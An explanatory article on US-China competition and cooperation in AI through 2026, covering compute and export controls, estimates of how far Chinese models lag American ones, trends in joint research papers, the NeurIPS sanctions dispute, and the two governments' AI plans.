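# The United States and China in the 2020s: from joint AI research to a spending race over frontier models

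## The two countries, the technology and what counts as a race

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI). Their scientists were once each other's most frequent AI research partners, and the number of joint papers grew quickly until about 2019. As of December 2026, both governments treat the most capable AI models as a strategic asset. They restrict the flow of chips and knowledge, watch each other's spending, and have begun their first regular talks on AI's dangers. Politicians, executives and journalists commonly call this a race. Observers disagree about how much of it comes from rivalry between the two states and how much companies competing for customers would have produced anyway. They also disagree about how it affects safety work, meaning research, testing, security measures and commitments that lower the chance of serious harm from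 AI.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, are two families of such models. Each model is a neural network, a program with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text or code in a vast collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. In post-training, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving an equation, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to good answers. The researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute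 in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. One reason for the gap is American export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of named goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a licence for it.

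More compute generally improves a model, but far less than proportionally. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from the same year, took less than a hundredth of that. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's combined measure of capability, and Kimi scored 145.1.

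Two practices help a laboratory with few chips to stay that close. Many Chinese developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model that anyone can download, run and modify, so each laboratory can build on the others' work. Some also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities at lower cost. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It is uncertain how much distillation helps. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude was part of the explanation for Moonshot's 2026 model, but far from all of it.

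Researchers have mostly moved from China to the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index.

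Much of the spending on AI is capital expenditure, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This 23-to-one ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out public money such as China's guidance funds, which use government money to steer private and state capital into chosen industries.

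### Why governments care

A model that writes software or does office work cheaply can raise output in many industries, and the country whose companies sell it collects the revenue. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the AI Index, lists productivity gains of 14 to 50%. Armed forces use AI to sift intelligence, plan supplies and steer drones. General-purpose models serve both civilian and military users, so a commercial lead also gives a country some military advantage.

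The evidence is more concrete for cyber operations. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. In July, the British and American government testing centres tested whether Kimi K3, then a week old, could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded company would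 be a harder target. Still, Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within days.

### Arms race, innovation race, diffusion

When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether AI development should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). His answer implies that the race has a finish line, and whether it does depends on what kind of race it is.

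In an arms race, each of two rivals builds up its military power because the other does. Britain and Germany had one over battleships before 1914. Such a race has no set end, because each side cares about its strength relative to the other's, and every new ship on one side makes the other side's ships less valuable. Two countries with large military budgets are in an arms race only if each is spending because the other is.

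In an innovation race, rivals spend to reach a discovery or product first, as firms do for a patent. Their nationality may matter little. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, found in July 2026 that the number of laboratories at the frontier had risen from two to six in six weeks. Four of them were American, and each would have had reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Similarly, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies that compete as fiercely with one another as with foreigners.

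A contest to spread a technology through the economy is slower, and both countries can gain from it. Success depends on how soon factories, hospitals and offices use the technology, and a country can do well with models that others invented. In Gul's view, American laboratories aim at artificial general intelligence, while China is more concerned with practical applications.

People often conflate these senses. Qian complains that opponents of slowing down bundle China's electricity, data, talent and adoption of AI into one claim that China is catching up, when the evidence shows its frontier models are months behind. The complaint is largely fair about the inputs, since abundant electricity does not replace the advanced chips that China lacks. It is weaker about adoption, because a government that worries about its share of world output has good reason to care who uses AI best, regardless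 of who has the best models.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wanted, because steps one takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

Suppose that states A and B want only to be safe from each other, and that neither lies or plans an attack. A trains a model to find holes in the software of its own power grid so that it can close them. B's analysts see a large data centre and a model that could also find holes in B's grid, so B trains one too. A's analysts know that their own project was defensive, but they read B's as hostile and recommend a bigger data centre.

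An example with invented numbers shows how little suspicion this takes. Suppose each state assigns a value of 4 to both holding back, 3 to building while the other holds back, 2 to both building, and 0 to holding back while the other builds. If A believes with probability *p* that B will hold back, then restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. If A thinks there is, say, a 60% chance that B will hold back, A will still build.

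In this example, anything that raises *p*, such as inspections or reliable talks, can stop the build-up. But if B values building alone at 5 and the other numbers stay the same, B wants an advantage more than mutual safety, so reassurance achieves nothing and A is right to build. Much of the argument about the United States and China is over which of these two cases is real.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that companies should slow the improvement of their models, but that the size of the American lead over China limits how much they can slow down. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Officials in Beijing cannot easily tell whether the United States is widening its lead to allow for caution or to gain an advantage.

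### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- **July 2017:** China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **February 2019:** President Trump signs an order that starts the American AI Initiative.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
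- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes an AI plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- **May 2026:** Trump visits China.
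- **16 July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.
- **8 September 2026:** American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower progress at the frontier, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backs him.
- **24 September 2026:** The date set for Xi's state visit to the United States.
- **Late November 2026:** Artificial Analysis scores the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese model at 47.

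### How far apart the best models are

Counting models is the crudest measure. Stanford HAI now credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025 and China with 35, up from the 50 and 30 reported in spring coverage of the same index, including Caixin Global's. The ratio is about five to three in both cases.

The most widely quoted figure in 2026 is a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, also from the AI Index. It is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users see two answers to their question and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. A percentage is an odd way to express the gap because these ratings have no natural zero. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that users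 prefer the leading model in about 56% of votes, so they could barely tell the two apart on the kinds of questions they asked.

Models differ more on harder questions. Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) but solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems on which some American models came close to 90%, The Decoder reported. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap on the LiveBench test shrank from 15% to 3% during 2026, with the 3% based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1. This estimate calls for some caution because the top models tend to score close together on easy tests.

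Rankings swing from month to month. After K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, The Korea Times noted; it fell because rivals had released new models. In late October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth, three points behind the leader, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the best Chinese model 18 points behind the leader, at 47 against 65. K3 alone had scored about 57 in July, so a best Chinese score of 47 in November makes sense only if Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Part of the decline is therefore probably due to the change in tests.

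A steadier measure is how long ago American models had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, estimates this with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model *i* as a student with ability θᵢ and each task *j* as a question with difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits this formula to results from many tests to get one ability score per model, then plots the scores against release dates. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese trend lines.

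By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44% to its 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, and a developer cannot easily train for a test it has never seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda and points out that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. Epoch AI, an independent source, nevertheless finds a lag close to CAISI's, averaging seven months since 2023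 and ranging from four to 14.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave a shorter estimate, putting the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the American frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. K3 may also have been less of a leap than the headlines suggested, since thezvi observed that its preliminary Epoch score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

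At the end of 2026, the best-supported estimate of China's lag in general ability is six to eight months. Epoch's most recent figure, which Ahmed cited in late November, is six to seven months. The "up to nine months" in that article's headline is a projection of how far behind Chinese laboratories could fall under chip limits and a crackdown on distillation. President Trump's "at least a year" is longer than any of these current estimates, though within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023. CAISI's newest published result, the July test of K3's cyber abilities, does not include a lag in months. The gap is much smaller in everyday use, but in July it was still large in the hardest mathematics. The evidence on cyber attack is mixed. K3 trailed badly in July, but by October a DeepSeek model had come second in a cybersecurity ranking that 박 reported. All these figures are based on released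 models, and a laboratory on either side may have something better in private.

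## Joint research papers between American and Chinese scientists, 2000 to 2026

Published scientific papers list their authors and the institutions where they work, so anyone with a large enough database can count how often scientists in the United States and China write papers together. These counts are the longest-running measure of cooperation between the two countries in AI. They rose for most of two decades, and researchers disagree about what has happened since 2019.

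The most detailed study, *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024), covers 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. Its data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of 263 million publications that Microsoft closed at the end of 2021. The data therefore stop before ChatGPT and the boom in large language models, and do not show what happened to joint work once AI became a very large business. The catalogue also lacks papers written in Chinese, which makes China's output look smaller than it is.

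Scientists in the United States led 25% of the papers, and scientists in China led 18%. The gap was much wider among the most-cited 1% of papers, at 44% to 11%. China already had slightly more AI scientists, about 105,000 to 94,000 in the United States. Fewer than 1,000 joint papers a year appeared before 2010, and joint papers were still a small fraction of either country's output at the end of the period.

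### What a foreign partner adds

AlShebli and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory. They called a paper joint if its last author worked in one of the two countries and at least one co-author worked in the other. They measured a paper's influence by its citations in the first two years.

Comparing the citations of joint papers with those of all other papers would be misleading. Joint papers have more authors on average, and the Chinese-led ones come more often from the 100 most influential AI institutions. Big teams and famous institutions tend to attract citations whether or not the foreign partner contributed anything. The study therefore uses coarsened exact matching, which compares joint papers only with papers that are similar in publication year, team size and the last author's institution.

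Suppose a professor at Peking University led a five-author paper in 2018 with one co-author at Stanford. Its matches are the other five-author papers of 2018 with a last author at Peking University and nobody in the United States. If, to use invented numbers, the joint paper drew 12 citations in two years and its matches averaged 10, the gain is 20%. The gain for each year is the average across that year's joint papers. Joint papers without a match are left out.

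Chinese-led papers with an American-based co-author drew more citations than matched papers without one throughout the period. American-led papers gained no citations from Chinese co-authors in the first decade, but gained significantly in the last five years. The gain was larger in AI than in any of the seven other fields of computer science that AlShebli and colleagues checked, including databases and computer security.

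The study also tested two other possible explanations for why joint papers received more citations. The best professors may attract both foreign partners and citations, so the study compared joint and other papers by the same last author. Scientists may also cite their compatriots, and a joint paper has compatriots in two countries, so the study counted only citations from abroad. Joint papers still received more citations in both tests. They also appeared more often at five leading conferences, including the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), where reviewers do not see the authors' names.

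Scientists may save their foreign partners for their most promising projects, since working across twelve time zones is hard to justify for a routine paper. If so, joint papers would do better even if the partnership improved nothing, and matching cannot rule this out. The study therefore gives strong evidence that joint papers are more influential, but weaker evidence that cooperation made them so. The evidence about safety is weaker still, because a citation count doesn't show whether a paper is about testing for dangerous behaviour or recognising faces.

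The United States may also benefit more than China from joint research. American scientists' papers with Chinese partners were more influential than their papers with partners from any other country that AlShebli and colleagues compared. Chinese scientists did better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with American ones. If that comparison holds up, the United States has more to lose from a separation than China does, contrary to the assumption behind American restrictions on joint research. The comparison was exploratory, though, and AlShebli and colleagues asked for further work before anyone relies on it.

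### People who moved

Joint work depends heavily on people who have lived in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China with scientists in China who had not, matching them on career length, number of papers and citations. Those who had moved had co-authors based in the United States on about 54% of their later papers, compared with about 3% for the others. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States had co-authors based in China on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for their peers.

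Some of this collaboration comes from scientists finishing papers with old colleagues after they move, but it lasts too long for that to be the only reason. The rate fell from 57% just after the move to 36% a decade later among scientists who moved to China, and rose from 45% to 51% over the same period among those who moved to the United States.

These figures probably understate the effect of migration, because the study counts people as movers only if they had published in one country before going to the other. A Chinese student who left for an American doctorate before publishing anything, which is common, is counted in the comparison group. Judging by their names, 96 to 99% of the movers in either direction had Asian ancestry, so much of the scientific link between the two countries is within the Chinese diaspora.

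The movement of researchers is therefore a leading indicator for joint papers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang track this movement in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and recorded where each earned a first degree and where each now works. They treat the country of the first degree as a person's origin.

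| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the United States for each American-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

The 2022 sample was much smaller, so its figures are less exact, but changes of 12 to 14 points are unlikely to be noise. They reflect more young people staying in China after their first degree, not large numbers of Chinese scientists leaving America. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives two likely reasons for staying, the jobs that China's AI industry offers and tighter American visa rules. It also followed up a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and found that most of the Chinese researchers among them who worked in the United States had not gone home. Qian's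 figure of 87 in 100 comes from this group.

In the 2025 data, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, and China had a net loss of 1,729. If researchers who move keep writing papers with their old colleagues for ten years or more, today's joint papers partly reflect migration in the 2010s. Fewer arrivals now would then reduce joint work well into the 2030s, even if both governments relaxed their rules immediately.

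### Growth, and a disputed peak

Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, about five times the number in 2010. The United States and Britain, the next most prolific pair, produced 3,560. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites a count of more than 46,000 joint papers over a decade by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. That averages about 4,600 a year, less than half of Stanford's figure for 2021. Growth over the decade is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the two sources probably count different kinds of paper.

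Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025, treating countries as points in a network and joint papers as the links between them. From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led by the United States formed the only centre. China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Cooperation peaked from 2017 to 2021, while relations between the governments were already worsening, and the network has been splitting since 2022. China publishes more, but the United States remains more influential in the network. Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that joint American and Chinese work peaked in 2019 and that its share has fallen in recent years.

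Others place the turn later or see no clear turn. Stanford HAI also found a peak in 2019, but only a slight decline afterwards, and Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the index, said it was unclear whether the dip was real, temporary or a result of late data. ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while Japanese government analysts found that joint papers across all the sciences fell by 5%.

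Much of this disagreement comes from differences in method. Zhang and colleagues used Web of Science, a selective index built around established journals. Microsoft Academic Graph gathered whatever its software could find, and ETO merges several sources. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences or post it online rather than in journals, so a journal-based index can miss changes in that work. The starting year also matters, because a rise from 2020 to 2021 is compatible with a peak in 2019 if the drop in 2020 was larger than the recovery.

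Whether collaboration appears to have grown or declined can also depend on whether one counts joint papers or computes their share of the total. In January 2026 WIRED reported that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number of joint papers rose by 5%, but the total number of papers grew by 18%, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. With so few joint papers, a difference of this size could easily be chance, so it is fairest to describe collaboration at the conference as steady.

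These figures are evidence against the idea that cooperation has collapsed. The 2025 conference had at least 141 collaborations between the two countries, although Ren Mengye, a New York University computer scientist who handled its communications, told The Wire China that he had observed "very few, if any". But two years of data cannot show whether the share was higher in 2019, and 3% is a small share for a conference where three quarters of the authors work in one of the two countries.

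WIRED's analysis also found that scientists in each country use the other's models without writing papers together. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Llama, the open-weight models of the American company Meta, and more than 60 papers by American authors used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A scientist can download a model without meeting anyone, applying for a visa or explaining a foreign contact to an employer. Some of the exchange that used to happen through joint projects may now happen through released weights, and a count of co-authors would miss it.

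The two countries are also each other's largest partners, or were until recently. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a study by the data company Digital Science, covering the period to 2024, which found that China was the strongest partner of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The sources together suggest that rapid growth ended around 2019, that the joint share has probably fallen since, and that the number of joint papers remains large.

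### Why the growth ended

The American government began scrutinising scientists with Chinese ties in 2018. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against the theft of trade secrets and technology, from that year until 2022. According to The Wire China, it came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists, mostly over money or other resources they had received from China.

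The best evidence that these investigations had an effect comes from medicine and biology. AlShebli and colleagues describe a study by Jia and others that found a marked decline in joint American and Chinese papers in the life sciences after the investigations. Jia's team also interviewed scientists with past, current or planned projects in China, who confirmed that the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue such projects. Their reluctance helps explain the decline. The effect may not be the same size in AI, because the health institutes fund little of the field's core research.

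For AI, the evidence is mostly testimony. Ren said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he is careful with Chinese colleagues, although all his research is public, because "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". If he is right, counting prosecutions understates the programme's effect, and ending the programme in 2022 would not have undone that effect.

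Visa rules affect joint research more slowly. In 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of certain graduate students and researchers from China, and a professor cited by The Wire China now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Each student who stays away also means one fewer scientist who later has colleagues in both countries.

The formal framework for cooperation also shrank. The two governments signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979 and renewed it about every five years. It lapsed in August 2024, and the version they signed that December covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the United States considers to include AI. The change probably has little direct effect on joint papers, because the agreement is a framework for projects between government bodies and professors never needed it to write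 a paper together. But it did give cautious university administrators another reason to refuse joint work.

China's government has discouraged foreign publication too. In 2020 its science ministry issued rules that encourage scholars to publish in domestic journals and that give international ones less weight in evaluations. AlShebli and colleagues list these rules among the possible obstacles to joint research. They are unlikely to have been a strong obstacle in AI, because Chinese scientists went on to publish more abroad. For AI World, a project that maps the industry, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at that year's NeurIPS conference and found that Beijing and Shanghai were among the field's three main hubs. By AI World's count, China passed the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor.

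That growth is one reason the joint share has fallen. If Chinese institutions publish 1,000 papers, 100 of them with Americans, and some years later publish 2,000, again with 100 joint ones, the joint share halves even though nobody has ended a partnership. Chinese scientists now have far more potential partners at home. Authors based in China accounted for 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher in the field, issued in 2025, double the 2020 level. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026, Chinese institutions made up about 40% of the affiliations on ordinary papers and American ones about 30%, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Among the 4% of papers the organisers picked for talks, the proportions were reversed.

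Stanford HAI noted that joint AI papers also declined slightly after 2019 between most other nations, including the United States, Canada and European countries. This suggests that the pandemic or late data, and not only politics, contributed to the first dip. Across all the sciences, though, the Japanese analysts found that American and Chinese joint papers fell by 5% in 2021 while international papers in general rose by 7%, so the pandemic does not explain that drop.

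Zhang and colleagues attribute the recent pattern increasingly to political intervention and industrial strategy. The split they describe begins in 2022, the year the United States restricted chip sales, which fits their explanation. But co-authorship networks can't show whether a scientist dropped an American partner out of fear or because they found a better one in China. Government action has its clearest link to joint work through the movement of people, because visa rules directly affect migration, which is strongly linked to co-authorship.

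Commercial competition also played a part. Companies in both countries now publish less of their best research, and they would have reason to hide it from domestic rivals even if the two governments were on good terms. Other commercial ties had the opposite effect. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego and ran a recruiting booth there. Such a booth benefits both the company and the conference, and it keeps researchers from the two countries in the same hall.

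### The NeurIPS dispute, March 2026

Four months later the same conference nearly excluded many Chinese companies. On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit organisation in San Diego, published its handbook for the December conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that, according to the handbook, the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions.

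The trouble came from the handbook's link to a Treasury search tool that covers several American sanctions lists of very different strictness. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which includes drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Another list only stops Americans from buying the securities of certain Chinese companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Because the tool covers both lists, a reader who looked up Huawei would find it and conclude that its researchers could not submit papers. Coverage of the rule also confused the lists. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, described the rule as a ban on Specially Designated Nationals that affected about 873 Chinese entities, but NeurIPS only later narrowed the rule to that list.

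Even the broad reading would have gone further than American law seems to require. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the reversal let an American engineering society keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

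The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it unless the rule changed. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) adds that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal.

On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national federation of scientific societies, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Two senior researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down roles at the conference, and Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, said she would not review papers that year.

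CAST acted on its criticism on Friday 27 March, when its *Statement* (2026) ended travel funding for NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also stopped accepting the conference's papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. This penalty is narrower than some reports suggested, because CAST runs only some of China's research programmes and the statement still allowed national societies to recognise the papers' academic influence.

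The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, replaced the link, and said it had never meant to restrict anyone more than the law required. The apology probably came too late to keep CAST from stopping its funding. Yicai Global (2026) reported that decision at 11:06 in the morning, when it was still Thursday evening in San Diego.

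The China Computer Federation accepted the explanation and dropped its boycott, but CAST kept its measures, according to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*. Over the next two weeks, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive, a scientist involved in one of them told The Wire China. The error lasted four days, but it gave advocates of a separate Chinese system an argument they could still use after it was corrected. As Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote online, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

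The dispute's effect on the conference is hard to judge. As of 5 December 2026, a day before the opening in Sydney, there are no public figures for submissions or attendance by country. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another had not decided whether to submit. Both spoke in the weeks before the May deadline, when people could still change their minds. NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, well above the previous year's number, and its organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group.

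Attendance figures, when they appear, will be hard to interpret because the main venue has moved from San Diego to Sydney. Chinese scientists no longer need an American visa to take part, which could hide the effect of a boycott. The Chinese share of accepted papers will be more informative, especially when compared with the roughly 40% at ICLR, which chose its papers before the dispute began.

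## How the two governments came to describe AI as a contest, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 China's government announced that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials treated the announcement as a challenge. By July 2025 both governments had published AI plans that were global in scope, and the American plan had the word "race" in its title. CAST's decision in March 2026 to move its travel money from NeurIPS to other conferences was consistent with China's 2017 aim.

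### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and lead overall by 2030. The cabinet also set a minimum size for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates) by 2030. Growing from the 2020 target to the 2030 target takes about 21% a year, which is fast but not unusual for a young technology industry.

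The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals and courts. It also wanted AI to detect shifts in the public's mood early, to help maintain social stability. It asked military and civilian researchers to share results and equipment, but let companies choose their own technical approach. It wanted the first AI laws and ethical rules in place by 2025, along with a system for assessing AI security (the Chinese word also means safety).

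The State Council described its foreign competitors as "the world's major developed countries" rather than naming the United States. It also acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and original theory, among other things, five years before the United States restricted chip sales to China.

The industry ministry soon followed with a three-year plan that set measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) put into English. China's plans also drew quick attention in the United States, where Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 and President Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019.

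### The American commission of 2021

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. The report's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called for $40 billion for AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and armed forces and intelligence agencies that were "AI-ready" by 2025.

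Schmidt and Work described China as America's peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They also wrote of a competition of values, and called China's use of AI for surveillance and repression a chilling precedent. In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, the commissioners explained that China's progress would not worry them if its government were not authoritarian and hostile to American interests. They thought China had moved faster than the United States because it had national plans to guide it.

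The commissioners, however, proposed "targeted disentanglement" rather than a clean break. They thought the United States should cut ties in a few sensitive sectors but keep up joint research and most trade. They also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with China on new technologies.

The American government acted on the competitive advice first. Congress approved about $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in July 2022, and the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China that October. Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, was one of several officials who laid the groundwork for the restrictions, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The two governments did not hold their first talks on AI until May 2024. Paul Triolo, a former American government analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials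 in 2021 and 2022 first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and that this worry narrowed into a concern about China. Some of the demand for chip controls therefore began as concern about safety.

### Two plans in one week, July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", with more than 90 proposed actions. Asia Times reported that it opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", which it compares to the space race. In the foreword, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The administration proposed to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. Alongside these measures for faster development, it proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test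 frontier models for national security risks.

The White House complained of political censorship in Chinese models and of Chinese companies' influence over international standards for facial recognition. The same day, Trump signed orders to speed up data centre construction and promote exports of American AI. In December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July, three days after the American plan appeared. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, it called for common technical standards and "global solidarity" to develop AI while keeping it safe, controllable and fair. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan does not name the United States, but its timing invited comparison with the American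 plan, and China was also competing for influence by offering AI to countries wary of Washington.

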